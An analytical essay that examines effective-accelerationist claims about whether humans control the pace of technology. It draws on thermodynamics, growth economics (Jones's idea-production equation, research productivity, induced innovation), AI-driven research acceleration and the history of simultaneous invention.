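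More dissipation doesn't generally make living things work better either. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modelled kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells using ATP as fuel. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation increased, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. Their model of a biological clock was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

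Some systems behave roughly as Verdon suggests. *Dissipation-driven selection in non-equilibrium chemical networks* (2019) describes simple reaction networks in which a temperature gradient keeps molecules in high-energy states, so selection and dissipation occur together. Even in these networks, molecules accumulate in the states on the fastest reaction pathways. *Kinetic asymmetry versus dissipation in the evolution of chemical systems* (2022) examines enzymes that drift along chemical gradients, and attributes the direction of the drift to kinetics and diffusion alone.

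### From molecules to economies

Verdon extends these results to firms, states and capitalism, well beyond the systems that England studied. Applying the inequality requires knowing how likely a change is to reverse itself. England could only estimate an upper limit on that probability for *E. coli*, a decimal that begins with tens of billions of zeros, and nobody can estimate how likely a car factory is to turn back into its raw materials.

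One can instead use the rate at which factories wear out, as Kolchinsky used the rate at which bacteria die. A factory that copied itself every ten years and lasted for fifty would have to produce at least ln 5, or 1.6, units of entropy per copy. At room temperature this corresponds to about 7 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, less than a tenth of the energy a cell gets from one molecule of ATP. An economy obeys the second law whether it grows or stagnates.

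The argument also changes its terms. In the early steps, matter turns free energy into entropy, but by the end civilization turns free energy into "utility". Dissipation and utility can move in opposite directions. An LED lamp gives as much light as a filament bulb for about a sixth of the power, so it dissipates less energy. An oil company that burns off unwanted gas dissipates much energy and gets nothing useful from it. The United States uses roughly as much energy as it did in 2000, although its economy has grown by more than half. Verdon could reply that efficient machines make energy services cheaper, so people use more of them and total energy use rises. That sometimes happens, but it depends on what people want to buy.

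### Climbing the Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed his scale in 1964, and the American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned it into a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a K of about 0.73. Reaching K = 1 would require 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times as much. If power use grows continuously at a constant annual rate r, that would take ln 500 / r years.

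| Annual growth in power use | Years until K = 1 |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 1% | about 620 |
| 2% | about 310 |
| 3% | about 207 |

All four paths are compatible with the second law. The difference between 2 and 3 percent growth is about a century, and the growth rate depends on how much people invest, what energy costs and what governments allow. The scale also does not show when any particular technology will arrive, since a society could use more power by building more of the machines it already has.

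Thermodynamics does create a difficulty as energy use approaches 10¹⁶ watts, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 20 watts per square metre, roughly five times the warming influence of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Energy from sunlight that the planet would have absorbed anyway would not add to this heat. Verdon wants civilization to look for energy beyond the Earth, which would avoid the problem if people also used the energy there.

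Even someone whose only aim was to produce entropy would have no general reason to hurry. Suppose two civilizations start with the same power use. One grows its use by 3 percent a year for 150 years and then collapses. The other grows its use by 2 percent a year for the 310 years it takes to reach K = 1. The slower one uses about eight times as much energy in total. England's equations can't show whether faster growth makes a collapse more likely.

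### The "will of the universe"

Verdon's last step moves from what is likely to what people should do. A reader commenting beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should return its nutrients to the ecosystem. Even if the doctor is right about what the universe wills, that is no reason to let her die. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that people did not resign themselves to nature's "penchant for infant death". The post adds that if people have a choice, nature's preference can't be very strong. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. Verdon's wording leaves room for such a choice, since he asks people to help the process accelerate and not to slow it down.

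He could also defend his goal by appealing to the value of intelligence. He wants intelligence and consciousness to spread to the stars, and does not particularly mind whether they do so in biological bodies. People who share that hope may well want faster technology for that reason, and they could keep their view even if England's theory turned out to be wrong.

### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a geologist at Duke University, also describes civilization as a physical system with its own dynamics, but he doesn't urge anyone to speed it up. In papers published in 2014, he used the word "technosphere" for the world's power grids, factories, farms, financial networks, governments and other built systems. He counted people among its parts, along with tractors and office memos. Haff argued that people created the technosphere but no longer control it, and one of his rules is that most people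 cannot significantly influence large technological systems. He suggested that the technosphere might follow a principle of maximum entropy production, under which a system settles into whatever state produces entropy fastest.

Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, accept part of this. For instance, companies that have paid for coal mines and oil wells want to recover their money, which slows the move to renewable energy. They also note that World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, has tracked global resource use remarkably well since the early 1970s, though it contains no planner who makes decisions. The fit is some evidence for Haff's view. But a model can fit because people kept behaving as its equations assume, which doesn't show that they couldn't have behaved differently.

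The physical principle gives the argument weaker support. Baiesi and Maes point out that rules of maximum or minimum entropy production generally hold only close to equilibrium, the state a system reaches when nothing drives it. An industrial economy is far from equilibrium.

Donges and colleagues mainly object that Haff overlooks what people can do together. A single person has little effect on the energy system, but governments and international bodies can direct technology on a large scale. Their examples are the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power. Haff could answer that governments are themselves parts of the technosphere, so in both cases it was only adjusting itself. Like Land's definition of capital, this answer would protect the theory from counterexamples without showing that anything is beyond control.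 Even if a government is part of a larger system, its decisions still affect when things happen.

Another of Haff's rules is that the technosphere has to keep most people alive and able to function, because it depends on their work. This gives people some leverage when they organize, as strikes show, though they would have less if machines could do the work.

Haff could still be right about a narrower claim, that people can do little to change how much energy the world uses. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with other chemicals, and Germany got its electricity from other sources, so neither decision changed that total much. But governments did change how widely CFCs and nuclear power spread, and the pace of a particular technology can vary a great deal while total energy use stays on the same path.

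## Markets, prices and research effort

Verdon argues in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that people should leave the uses of a new technology to the market, because he thinks markets adapt better than central planners. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same case to a larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". Andreessen borrows Land's idea of a techno-capital machine and lists Verdon's pseudonym among his "patron saints".

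But Andreessen disagrees with Land about whether people control technology. He writes that people "will always be the masters of technology", and he defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology. He also says nuclear power stopped spreading because of the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He therefore believes that people can speed up or slow down technological change, and he objects to planners because he thinks they choose badly.

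### Why planners might choose badly

Andreessen relies on Hayek's argument against central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) was a response to Oskar Lange's defence of market socialism, according to the publisher Liberty Fund. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which steamers have room for more cargo. Official statistics lose such details by lumping them together.

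Prices let people respond to events they don't know about. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce. Inventors can also see from the high price that a substitute would be profitable.

Hayek's essay is mainly about using existing resources well, though, and he concedes that, for scientific knowledge, "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position", although somebody still has to choose the experts. Andreessen leaves this out and says that the centre "knows nothing". Research needs both scientific and practical knowledge. A panel of chemists may know which battery materials look promising, while a factory manager knows that the electrodes keep cracking.

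The manifesto also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value. Andreessen takes this as proof that innovation in a market mostly benefits everyone else. The estimate also implies that markets fund too little research. If a project would cost $10 million and bring society $100 million in benefits, a firm that expects to capture 2 percent of those benefits would earn only $2 million, so it won't start. A government could then hasten useful technology by paying for research, even if officials knew less than firms about most other things.

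Verdon adds that society is a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until the outcome is unpredictable. Regulators see only part of it and use models simple enough for people to understand, so he thinks accurate control is practically impossible. This is a good argument against detailed plans, since a ministry that backs one reactor design for twenty years may well have chosen the wrong one.

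The chaotic nature of technological change is a weaker argument against human influence over its pace. The weather is chaotic too, and nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but we know July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a government that doubles spending on battery research can't know which laboratory will succeed, but it can reasonably expect success to come sooner.

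### What Fisher's theorem assumes

Verdon also appeals to the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In Verdon's version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much fitness differs among its members. He concludes that rules that make firms more alike slow adaptation.

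A simple version of the theorem is easy to derive. Suppose that type i makes up a share p_i of a population and grows at the rate w_i, which is its fitness. Average fitness is w̄ = Σ p_i w_i. A type that grows faster than average gains share, so dp_i/dt = p_i (w_i − w̄). It follows that

dw̄/dt = Var(w) + Σ p_i (dw_i/dt)

The first term is the effect of selection, which is never negative. The second is the average change in the fitness of the types themselves, for instance because the climate has changed or their rivals have improved. Fisher's theorem covers only the first term. It also counts only inherited differences in fitness, and in sexual species only the part that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. Fisher expected a worsening environment to cancel much of the gain, so he did not predict that average fitness would keep rising.

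Firms fit these assumptions poorly. They copy one another and change their methods, so their differences don't pass down as genes do. Selection also reduces the variation in growth rates that it depends on. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2 percent a year and the other half of firms growing at 10 percent. The average growth rate is 6 percent, and in the first year it rises by 0.16 percentage points. After fifty years the faster firms make up 98 percent of the economy, and the average rises by only about 0.01 percentage points a year. Any further gain requires new kinds of firm or product, and the theorem doesn't explain how those arise.

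Fitness in the theorem also means growth, whether or not the growth is useful. A company that expands by lobbying for protection from competitors counts as fit.

Verdon could argue without the theorem that people should try several approaches when nobody knows which will work. That is sensible, but it doesn't favour private over public money, because a public agency can add variety by funding ten rival laboratories, and variety falls when a company buys up its competitors.

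### An equation for new ideas

Economists have a more direct way to describe the pace of invention. The standard equation comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, measured by what they allow people to produce. For a single technology, it can be a measure of performance such as the density of components on a chip.
- dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas add to that stock.
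- L is research effort, usually the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ describes the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas at any given time. If λ is below 1, they produce less than twice as many, for example because they duplicate one another's work.
- φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If φ is negative, people have already made the easy discoveries and the rest are harder.

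Human choice affects the pace of technological change mainly through L. Students decide whether to train as scientists, and firms and governments decide how many to hire and which problems to give them.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the denominator of this fraction grows as ideas accumulate, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. Steady growth requires more and more researchers. If their number grows at rate n, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn/(1−φ).

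Suppose that a government doubles the number of researchers, and that number then keeps growing at the rate n. If λ is 1, the growth rate of ideas doubles at once. But as A rises faster, so does the denominator, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. The stock of ideas stays permanently larger than it would have been, eventually four times as large if φ is 0.5 and 26 percent larger if φ is −2.

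The temporary boost can last a long time. If λ is 1 and research effort normally grows by 1 percent a year, about half of a small boost to growth remains after 70 years. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) attributes only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in the model. The rest came from more education, better use of people's talents and a larger share of people doing research. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) also attribute over three quarters of growth since 1950 to education and research intensity, and expect growth to slow as those stop rising. Growth over these decades therefore depended heavily on things that families, firms and governments had at least partly chosen.

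### The rising cost of Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether the same number of researchers can keep producing the same percentage growth. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

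In an earlier version of the paper, circulated in 2017, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. From 1971 to 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while chip density kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Growth per researcher therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Even on their most conservative count of the relevant spending, growth per researcher fell eightfold.

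"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research effort across the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold. It also finds that research productivity declined for most of the crops and diseases it examines. By one measure, productivity rose in cotton research, and in cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary, objects that steady exponential growth is an odd standard. By its count, chips are 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it isn't surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. Each researcher today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971. Bloom and colleagues largely accept this, and say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Either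 way, the industry could keep to Moore's timetable only by hiring more and more researchers.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the hiring mattered. For chips they put φ at about 0.8. If λ is 1 and companies had kept research effort at its 1971 level, the equation implies that chips would have been about 1,000 times as dense in 2014 as in 1971. The actual increase was about 3 million-fold, and chips reached the 1,000-fold mark in about 1991. Without the extra researchers, the chips of 1991 would have arrived about 23 years late. This estimate assumes that all the progress came from the industry's own research, although discoveries in other fields probably contributed too.

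Similar arithmetic applies to other goals. When λ is 1, A reaches a given level once cumulative research effort reaches a fixed total. The table assumes effort grows by 4.3 percent a year, the American average since the 1930s.

| Years until the goal on present plans | With effort doubled from now on | With effort halved from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 17 |
| 20 | 12 | 31 |
| 50 | 36 | 65 |
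| 100 | 84 | 116 |

Doubling research effort nearly halves the wait for a close goal, but it never brings a goal forward by more than about 16 years, the time effort takes to double anyway. A lasting change in how fast effort grows has no such limit.

### Evidence that incentives move invention

Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept hiring because demand for better chips grew so quickly. It is hard to prove that demand causes research, since a scientific breakthrough can increase both. Economists have therefore looked for changes in demand that had little to do with scientific progress.

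In his 2002 paper *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, David Popp examined American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies, including solar energy and heat pumps. He compared these technologies' share of all patents with the price of energy, allowing for how much useful knowledge inventors already had. He found a long-run elasticity of about 0.35, meaning a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually raised the share by about 3.5 percent. More than half of the response came within five years. Because Popp measured a share of patents, his results show that inventors turned towards energy, but not whether they invented more in total.

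In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American baby boomers to measure how market size affects drug development. As this generation grew older, the market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take. The shift resulted from births decades earlier, so drug research could hardly have caused it. Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 percent increase in a drug's potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. In 2015 Pierre Dubois and colleagues also found that larger markets attract more new drugs, but they estimated that a 1 percent increase led to only about 0.2 percent more drugs with new active ingredients.

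In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, also from 2004, Amy Finkelstein studied American policies that had made particular vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund for people injured by certain childhood vaccines, which reduced the manufacturers' legal risk. In 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared the diseases these policies affected with similar diseases they did not, and found that the policies led to about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. She found little sign of a response at earlier stages, such as patenting. Companies may have been finishing vaccines they had already begun to develop, in which case higher rewards speed up the late stages of invention more readily than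 the early ones.

### Who makes the market

The demand in Finkelstein's study came largely from government decisions, and governments also shape the rewards for invention in many other ways. A carbon tax raises the price of energy from fossil fuels, and Popp's results suggest that inventors would respond. A patent protects an inventor from copying for up to 20 years. Since 1983, American law has offered companies tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for drugs that treat rare diseases, because such drugs have few paying customers. Governments also pay for much of the basic research that companies build on, and for educating the researchers who do it.

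*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* accuses effective accelerationists of wanting to manage 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system, but no rich country has such a system today. Someone who wants to leave technology to the market still has to say how long patents should last, who should pay for universities and what companies should owe for the harm they cause. Each answer speeds up some technologies and delays others.

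In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen includes basic research, welfare and defence among the things that market wealth can pay for. He also praises President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, although he writes that central planning is "doomed to fail".

More funding can't increase research immediately, because training a scientist takes years. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that when the US government spends more on research, part of the money raises the salaries of existing scientists and engineers. He estimated that studies that ignore this may overstate the effect of the spending by 30 to 50 percent. A subsidy can also draw researchers away from other fields, speeding up one technology while slowing another. Governments can therefore change total research effort more over a generation than over a few years.

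### When AI systems do the research

AI could remove that limit. A company with enough chips can run more copies of an AI researcher without waiting for more people to train as researchers, and each improvement in its algorithms can make every copy better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's equation to cover this. In its version, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing to train an AI model of a given ability. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms.

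They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In the notation used above, the condition is

φ + (a × b) > 1

where a is the percentage by which research speeds up when AI capabilities rise by 1 percent, and b is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. AI assistance thus works like an increase in φ. If the total stays below 1, extra effort still gives only a temporary boost to growth, though it raises the level of technology by more than before. Above 1, each advance makes the next percentage gain come faster.

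Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to this threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models. They calculate that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to reach the threshold. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using its AI, Claude. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when such gains were close to zero, so the reported gain works out to about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is increasing. They concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but appeared to be getting stronger.

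The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as in one estimate they cite, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would be enough. If research inputs have instead been growing fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 22 percent. Inputs may well be growing faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

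Even below the threshold, the loop magnifies the effect of human decisions. With the model's main figures and no help from AI, doubling both researchers and computing would eventually double algorithmic efficiency. If AI helps at 9 percent per point, the same doubling raises efficiency about fivefold.

People would also keep some control above the threshold. If λ is 1 and the other terms stay constant, halving both researchers and computing still doubles the time needed to reach a given capability. But doubling adds ten years to a ten-year wait and only six months to a six-month wait. Land's worry about shrinking time for decisions would then have a firmer basis than it has in his own argument.

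The acceleration might also end. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated all the computing needed for that step, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of growth, with the fastest progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. AI could then improve rapidly at software and mathematics while its effect on the rest of the economy grew more slowly.

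Computing power may be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements in algorithms so far work best in very large training runs, so capabilities might stall if the supply of computing power stopped growing. Local opposition already affects that supply. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If governments limited the supply, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that need fewer chips, just as inventors turned to energy technology when energy became expensive. The limit would then delay AI by less than past trends suggest.

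## Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order

Money and researchers can't bring forward an invention whose prerequisites don't exist yet. A Roman emperor couldn't have had a radio built, because nobody knew how to generate radio waves. In their October 2025 essay for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues base their first argument that people don't control technology on this point. They call the network of prerequisites among inventions a "tech tree", a term from strategy games, and write that it is "discovered, not forged". Telescopes, for example, required lens grinding, and electric lighting required a way to generate electricity.

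Barnett and colleagues argue that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that somebody soon finds it once its prerequisites exist. They support this with two observations. First, separate inventors often make the same thing at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for very similar telephones. Second, societies that had no contact developed many of the same things. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, currency, a nobility and tax collectors.

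### What prerequisites can fix

Prerequisites limit the order of inventions without settling their dates:

arrival of an invention = arrival of its last prerequisite + time to develop it

Suppose that invention A takes 10 years to develop. B and C both depend on A, and then take another 5 and 7 years.

| | A arrives | B arrives | C arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present plans | year 10 | year 15 | year 17 |
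| All research at half speed | year 20 | year 30 | year 34 |
| Research on C at double speed | year 10 | year 15 | year 13.5 |

Suppose invention C depends on A, and B is due before C although neither depends on the other. Slowing all research would delay all three without changing their order. Speeding up C can put it ahead of B, but no amount of money could do that if C needed B. Extra money for C also achieves nothing until A exists.

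Even a completely fixed order would therefore not determine the pace. To reach a conclusion about pace, Barnett and colleagues must also claim that somebody promptly takes every step that becomes possible. Their main evidence for this claim is simultaneous invention.

### A century of lists

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber used the same evidence in 1917. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, published in 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, called such cases multiples and examined 264 of them. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he suggested that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". He thought many discoveries seem to have a single discoverer only because other people stopped work when they heard that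 someone else had succeeded.

Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) extended the argument from single inventions to the whole history of production. Heilbroner, an economist, believed that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", from the hand mill to the steam mill, then to hydroelectric and nuclear power. As evidence, he cited simultaneous invention, the lack of sudden leaps and scientists' ability to roughly predict what technology will be able to do decades ahead. He also expected a sequence because people cannot apply knowledge they don't have or build machines whose parts their workshops can't make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine required large iron cylinders with accurately fitting pistons, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to produce in the 18th century.

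The order of inventions that Heilbroner proposes is too strict. A hydroelectric plant contains no steam engine. It needs turbines, generators and good machine tools. Those tools improved in the workshops of the steam age, but steam may not have been necessary. Heilbroner admits that in arguments of this kind it is easy to mistake what came first for what had to come first. He also makes no claim about dates, and writes that predictability doesn't allow anyone to draw up "future timetables of technical discovery".

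### How independent the inventors were

Hall and Héroult worked separately but had much in common. Héroult had read a French chemist's book on aluminium as a teenager, and Hall learned about the metal from a professor who had studied in Germany. Both also benefited from the spread of the dynamo, which had recently made large electric currents affordable. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that scientists who work far apart respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces".

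If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had his process in 1886, from Héroult. But if dynamos had remained expensive, both men would probably have failed. Independent invention by two people is therefore good evidence that neither was necessary, but it is not evidence about a decision that affects the whole field, because such a decision would delay both of them.

When wars and political divisions have cut scientists off from one another, their work has diverged. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger which found that the share of citations going to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 percent after the First World War began. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike each year until the war ended. The war gave each side different practical problems, so lost contact may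 not explain all of the difference. According to Clancy, during the Cold War, which lasted longer, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans had largely neglected. Persi Diaconis of Harvard said he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until he could ask a Soviet colleague, whose compatriots had done a lot of work on such questions.

Some famous pairs on the lists are also less alike, or less independent, than they appear. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), notes that Thomas Hancock began work on vulcanized rubber after getting hold of a sample of Charles Goodyear's, and that Peter Durand seems simply to have patented Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. Carl de Laval and Charles Parsons invented different types of steam turbine in the 1880s. Even the telephone may not be a true multiple. One of Bell's biographers thought Gray had the idea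 only after hearing rumours of Bell's plans, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, while the journalist Seth Shulman has argued that Bell copied Gray.

### How common multiples are

Lists of simultaneous inventions can't show how common such inventions are, because nobody compiles a matching list of inventions with one inventor. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which find that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Broader counts give much lower figures. Clancy uses a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics to estimate that a rival published first in about 2.5 percent of research projects. A database of protein structures, which records work before publication, gives 2.9 percent. A count of formal disputes over who invented something first gives about 0.02 percent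 for American patents.

Potter instead examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a list on Wikipedia. He found that more than one inventor succeeded or came close in 72 cases, or 38 percent. More than one person made some effort toward 105 of the inventions, but that count includes people who only described an idea. Julius Lilienfeld, for instance, patented a kind of transistor in 1926 that nobody could have made to work with the materials of the time.

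Important problems attract more people, which explains much of the gap between these estimates. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy therefore compares knowledge to a tree with a secure trunk, whose branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere. Discoveries whose importance nobody foresees are the most fragile, since few people look for them. Potter is less worried. His list includes inventions that only later proved important, such as electrical induction, and it still contains many that more than one person made independently. But the list includes only inventions that somebody made, so it can't show how many inventions people overlooked.

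### How much luck multiples allow

A simple model can estimate the number that people overlooked. Suppose that a discovery has become possible, and that on average μ people would make it independently within some period, such as the few years before an announcement causes everyone else to stop looking. If each success is a matter of chance and doesn't affect the others, the number of finders follows the Poisson distribution:

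P(k finders) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

| Average number of finders (μ) | Nobody finds it | One person does | Two or more do | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

When μ is 1, people miss 37 percent of the available discoveries during the period. Historians see only the other 63 percent, and 42 percent of those are multiples. The historical record can therefore contain many multiples even if luck decides whether each discovery comes in that period or later. Potter's 38 percent corresponds to a μ of about 0.9, at which people would miss 41 percent. He counted near-successes and efforts that were sometimes many years apart, so this calculation is only an illustration.

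A discovery missed in one period may come in a later one. Suppose that μ stays at 1 for each five-year period. The average wait is then five years, with 14 percent of discoveries still missing after 10 years and 5 percent after 15. Nearly all arrive eventually, but if half as many people are looking, the average wait doubles to 10 years. The inevitability thesis can therefore be true of every discovery in the model while people still have a great deal of control over when each one arrives.

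Merton argued that historians know who made a discovery but rarely know how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many scientists it takes to make success likely. He warned that if governments cut the number of scientists working on a problem to avoid duplication, a discovery could become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He also thought that one scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. On that view, even a genius mainly affects when discoveries are made.

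Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the Poisson model on a database of more than 40 million papers. They used an index that is high when later authors cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. They selected 12,564 influential papers with high scores and counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same earlier work. The number of successors per earlier work did not follow a Poisson distribution. A few earlier works had many successors, while most had few. Three other collections, including Merton's, showed the same long tail.

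They take their results to support Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable. But a long tail leaves more room for missed discoveries than the simple model does. If half of all discoveries have a μ of 0.2 and the other half 1.8, the average is still 1, and two or more people find about 28 percent, much as before. Yet people now miss 49 percent instead of 37. Counting multiples alone would not reveal the difference.

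The index is also a rough measure. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), one missing citation can move it from its lowest value to its highest. Two papers can displace the same work without being independent. Li and colleagues describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, although Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin and Gosling's X-ray results. Li and colleagues also say that funding and institutions shape how and when breakthroughs happen, so their conclusion about pace is close to that of Merton's critics.

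### When a discovery goes missing

When a discovery is lost or never published, historians can see how long other people took to make it again. The English scientist Henry Cavendish left much of his work unpublished. In the early 1770s he found that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance, a law Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current that Georg Ohm published in 1827. Merton cited Cavendish as evidence that discoveries will come again. Other people did make both of these discoveries again, but after gaps of about 12 and 46 years.

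Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and few scientists took notice. In 1900 three botanists reported similar results within a few months of each other, though historians doubt that one of them, Erich von Tschermak, had understood the laws. The events of 1900 are a standard example of a multiple, but they also show that biologists went without an important idea for 34 years. In statistics, *Re-inventing Willis* traces one mathematical model from Udny Yule in 1925 to the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1949 and two computer scientists in 1999.

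Clancy estimates how long it would take someone else to complete a research project that a scientist abandons. If an ordinary project has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being completed each year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will have completed it after 20 years. For an important project with a 10 percent annual chance of completion, that chance falls to 12 percent. The average delay would be about 40 years for the ordinary project and 10 for the important one. These estimates assume that the annual chance stays constant, but progress in neighbouring fields may make a neglected discovery easier to find, or may lead everyone elsewhere.

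### Two hemispheres

The Americas are a better test than pairs of inventors, because their inhabitants had almost no contact with Eurasia for more than 10,000 years. Some of the similarities that Barnett and colleagues see may still have a shared origin, since the first Americans brought fire, stone tools and cordage from Asia. Others, such as writing, clearly arose separately. The table gives rough archaeological dates, which new finds continue to change.

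| Technique | Western Eurasia | Mesoamerica before 1519 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing crops | 9500 BC | 8000 BC |
| Smelting metal | 5000 BC | AD 650 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 3500 BC | never, apart from wheeled figurines |
| Writing | 3300 BC | 600 BC |
| Smelting iron | before 1200 BC | never |
| Treating rubber to make it more elastic | early 19th century AD | 1600 BC |

The two regions developed several of the same techniques, which supports a loose version of the tech tree, but they did so between 1,500 and more than 5,000 years apart and in different orders. People in western Eurasia smelted metal well before they wrote, while people in Mesoamerica wrote more than 1,000 years before they smelted metal, a skill that probably came from South America. The Incas ran an empire with bronze tools but no writing, and kept their tax records and other accounts on knotted cords. This variation is to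 be expected, because neither writing nor metalworking depends on the other.

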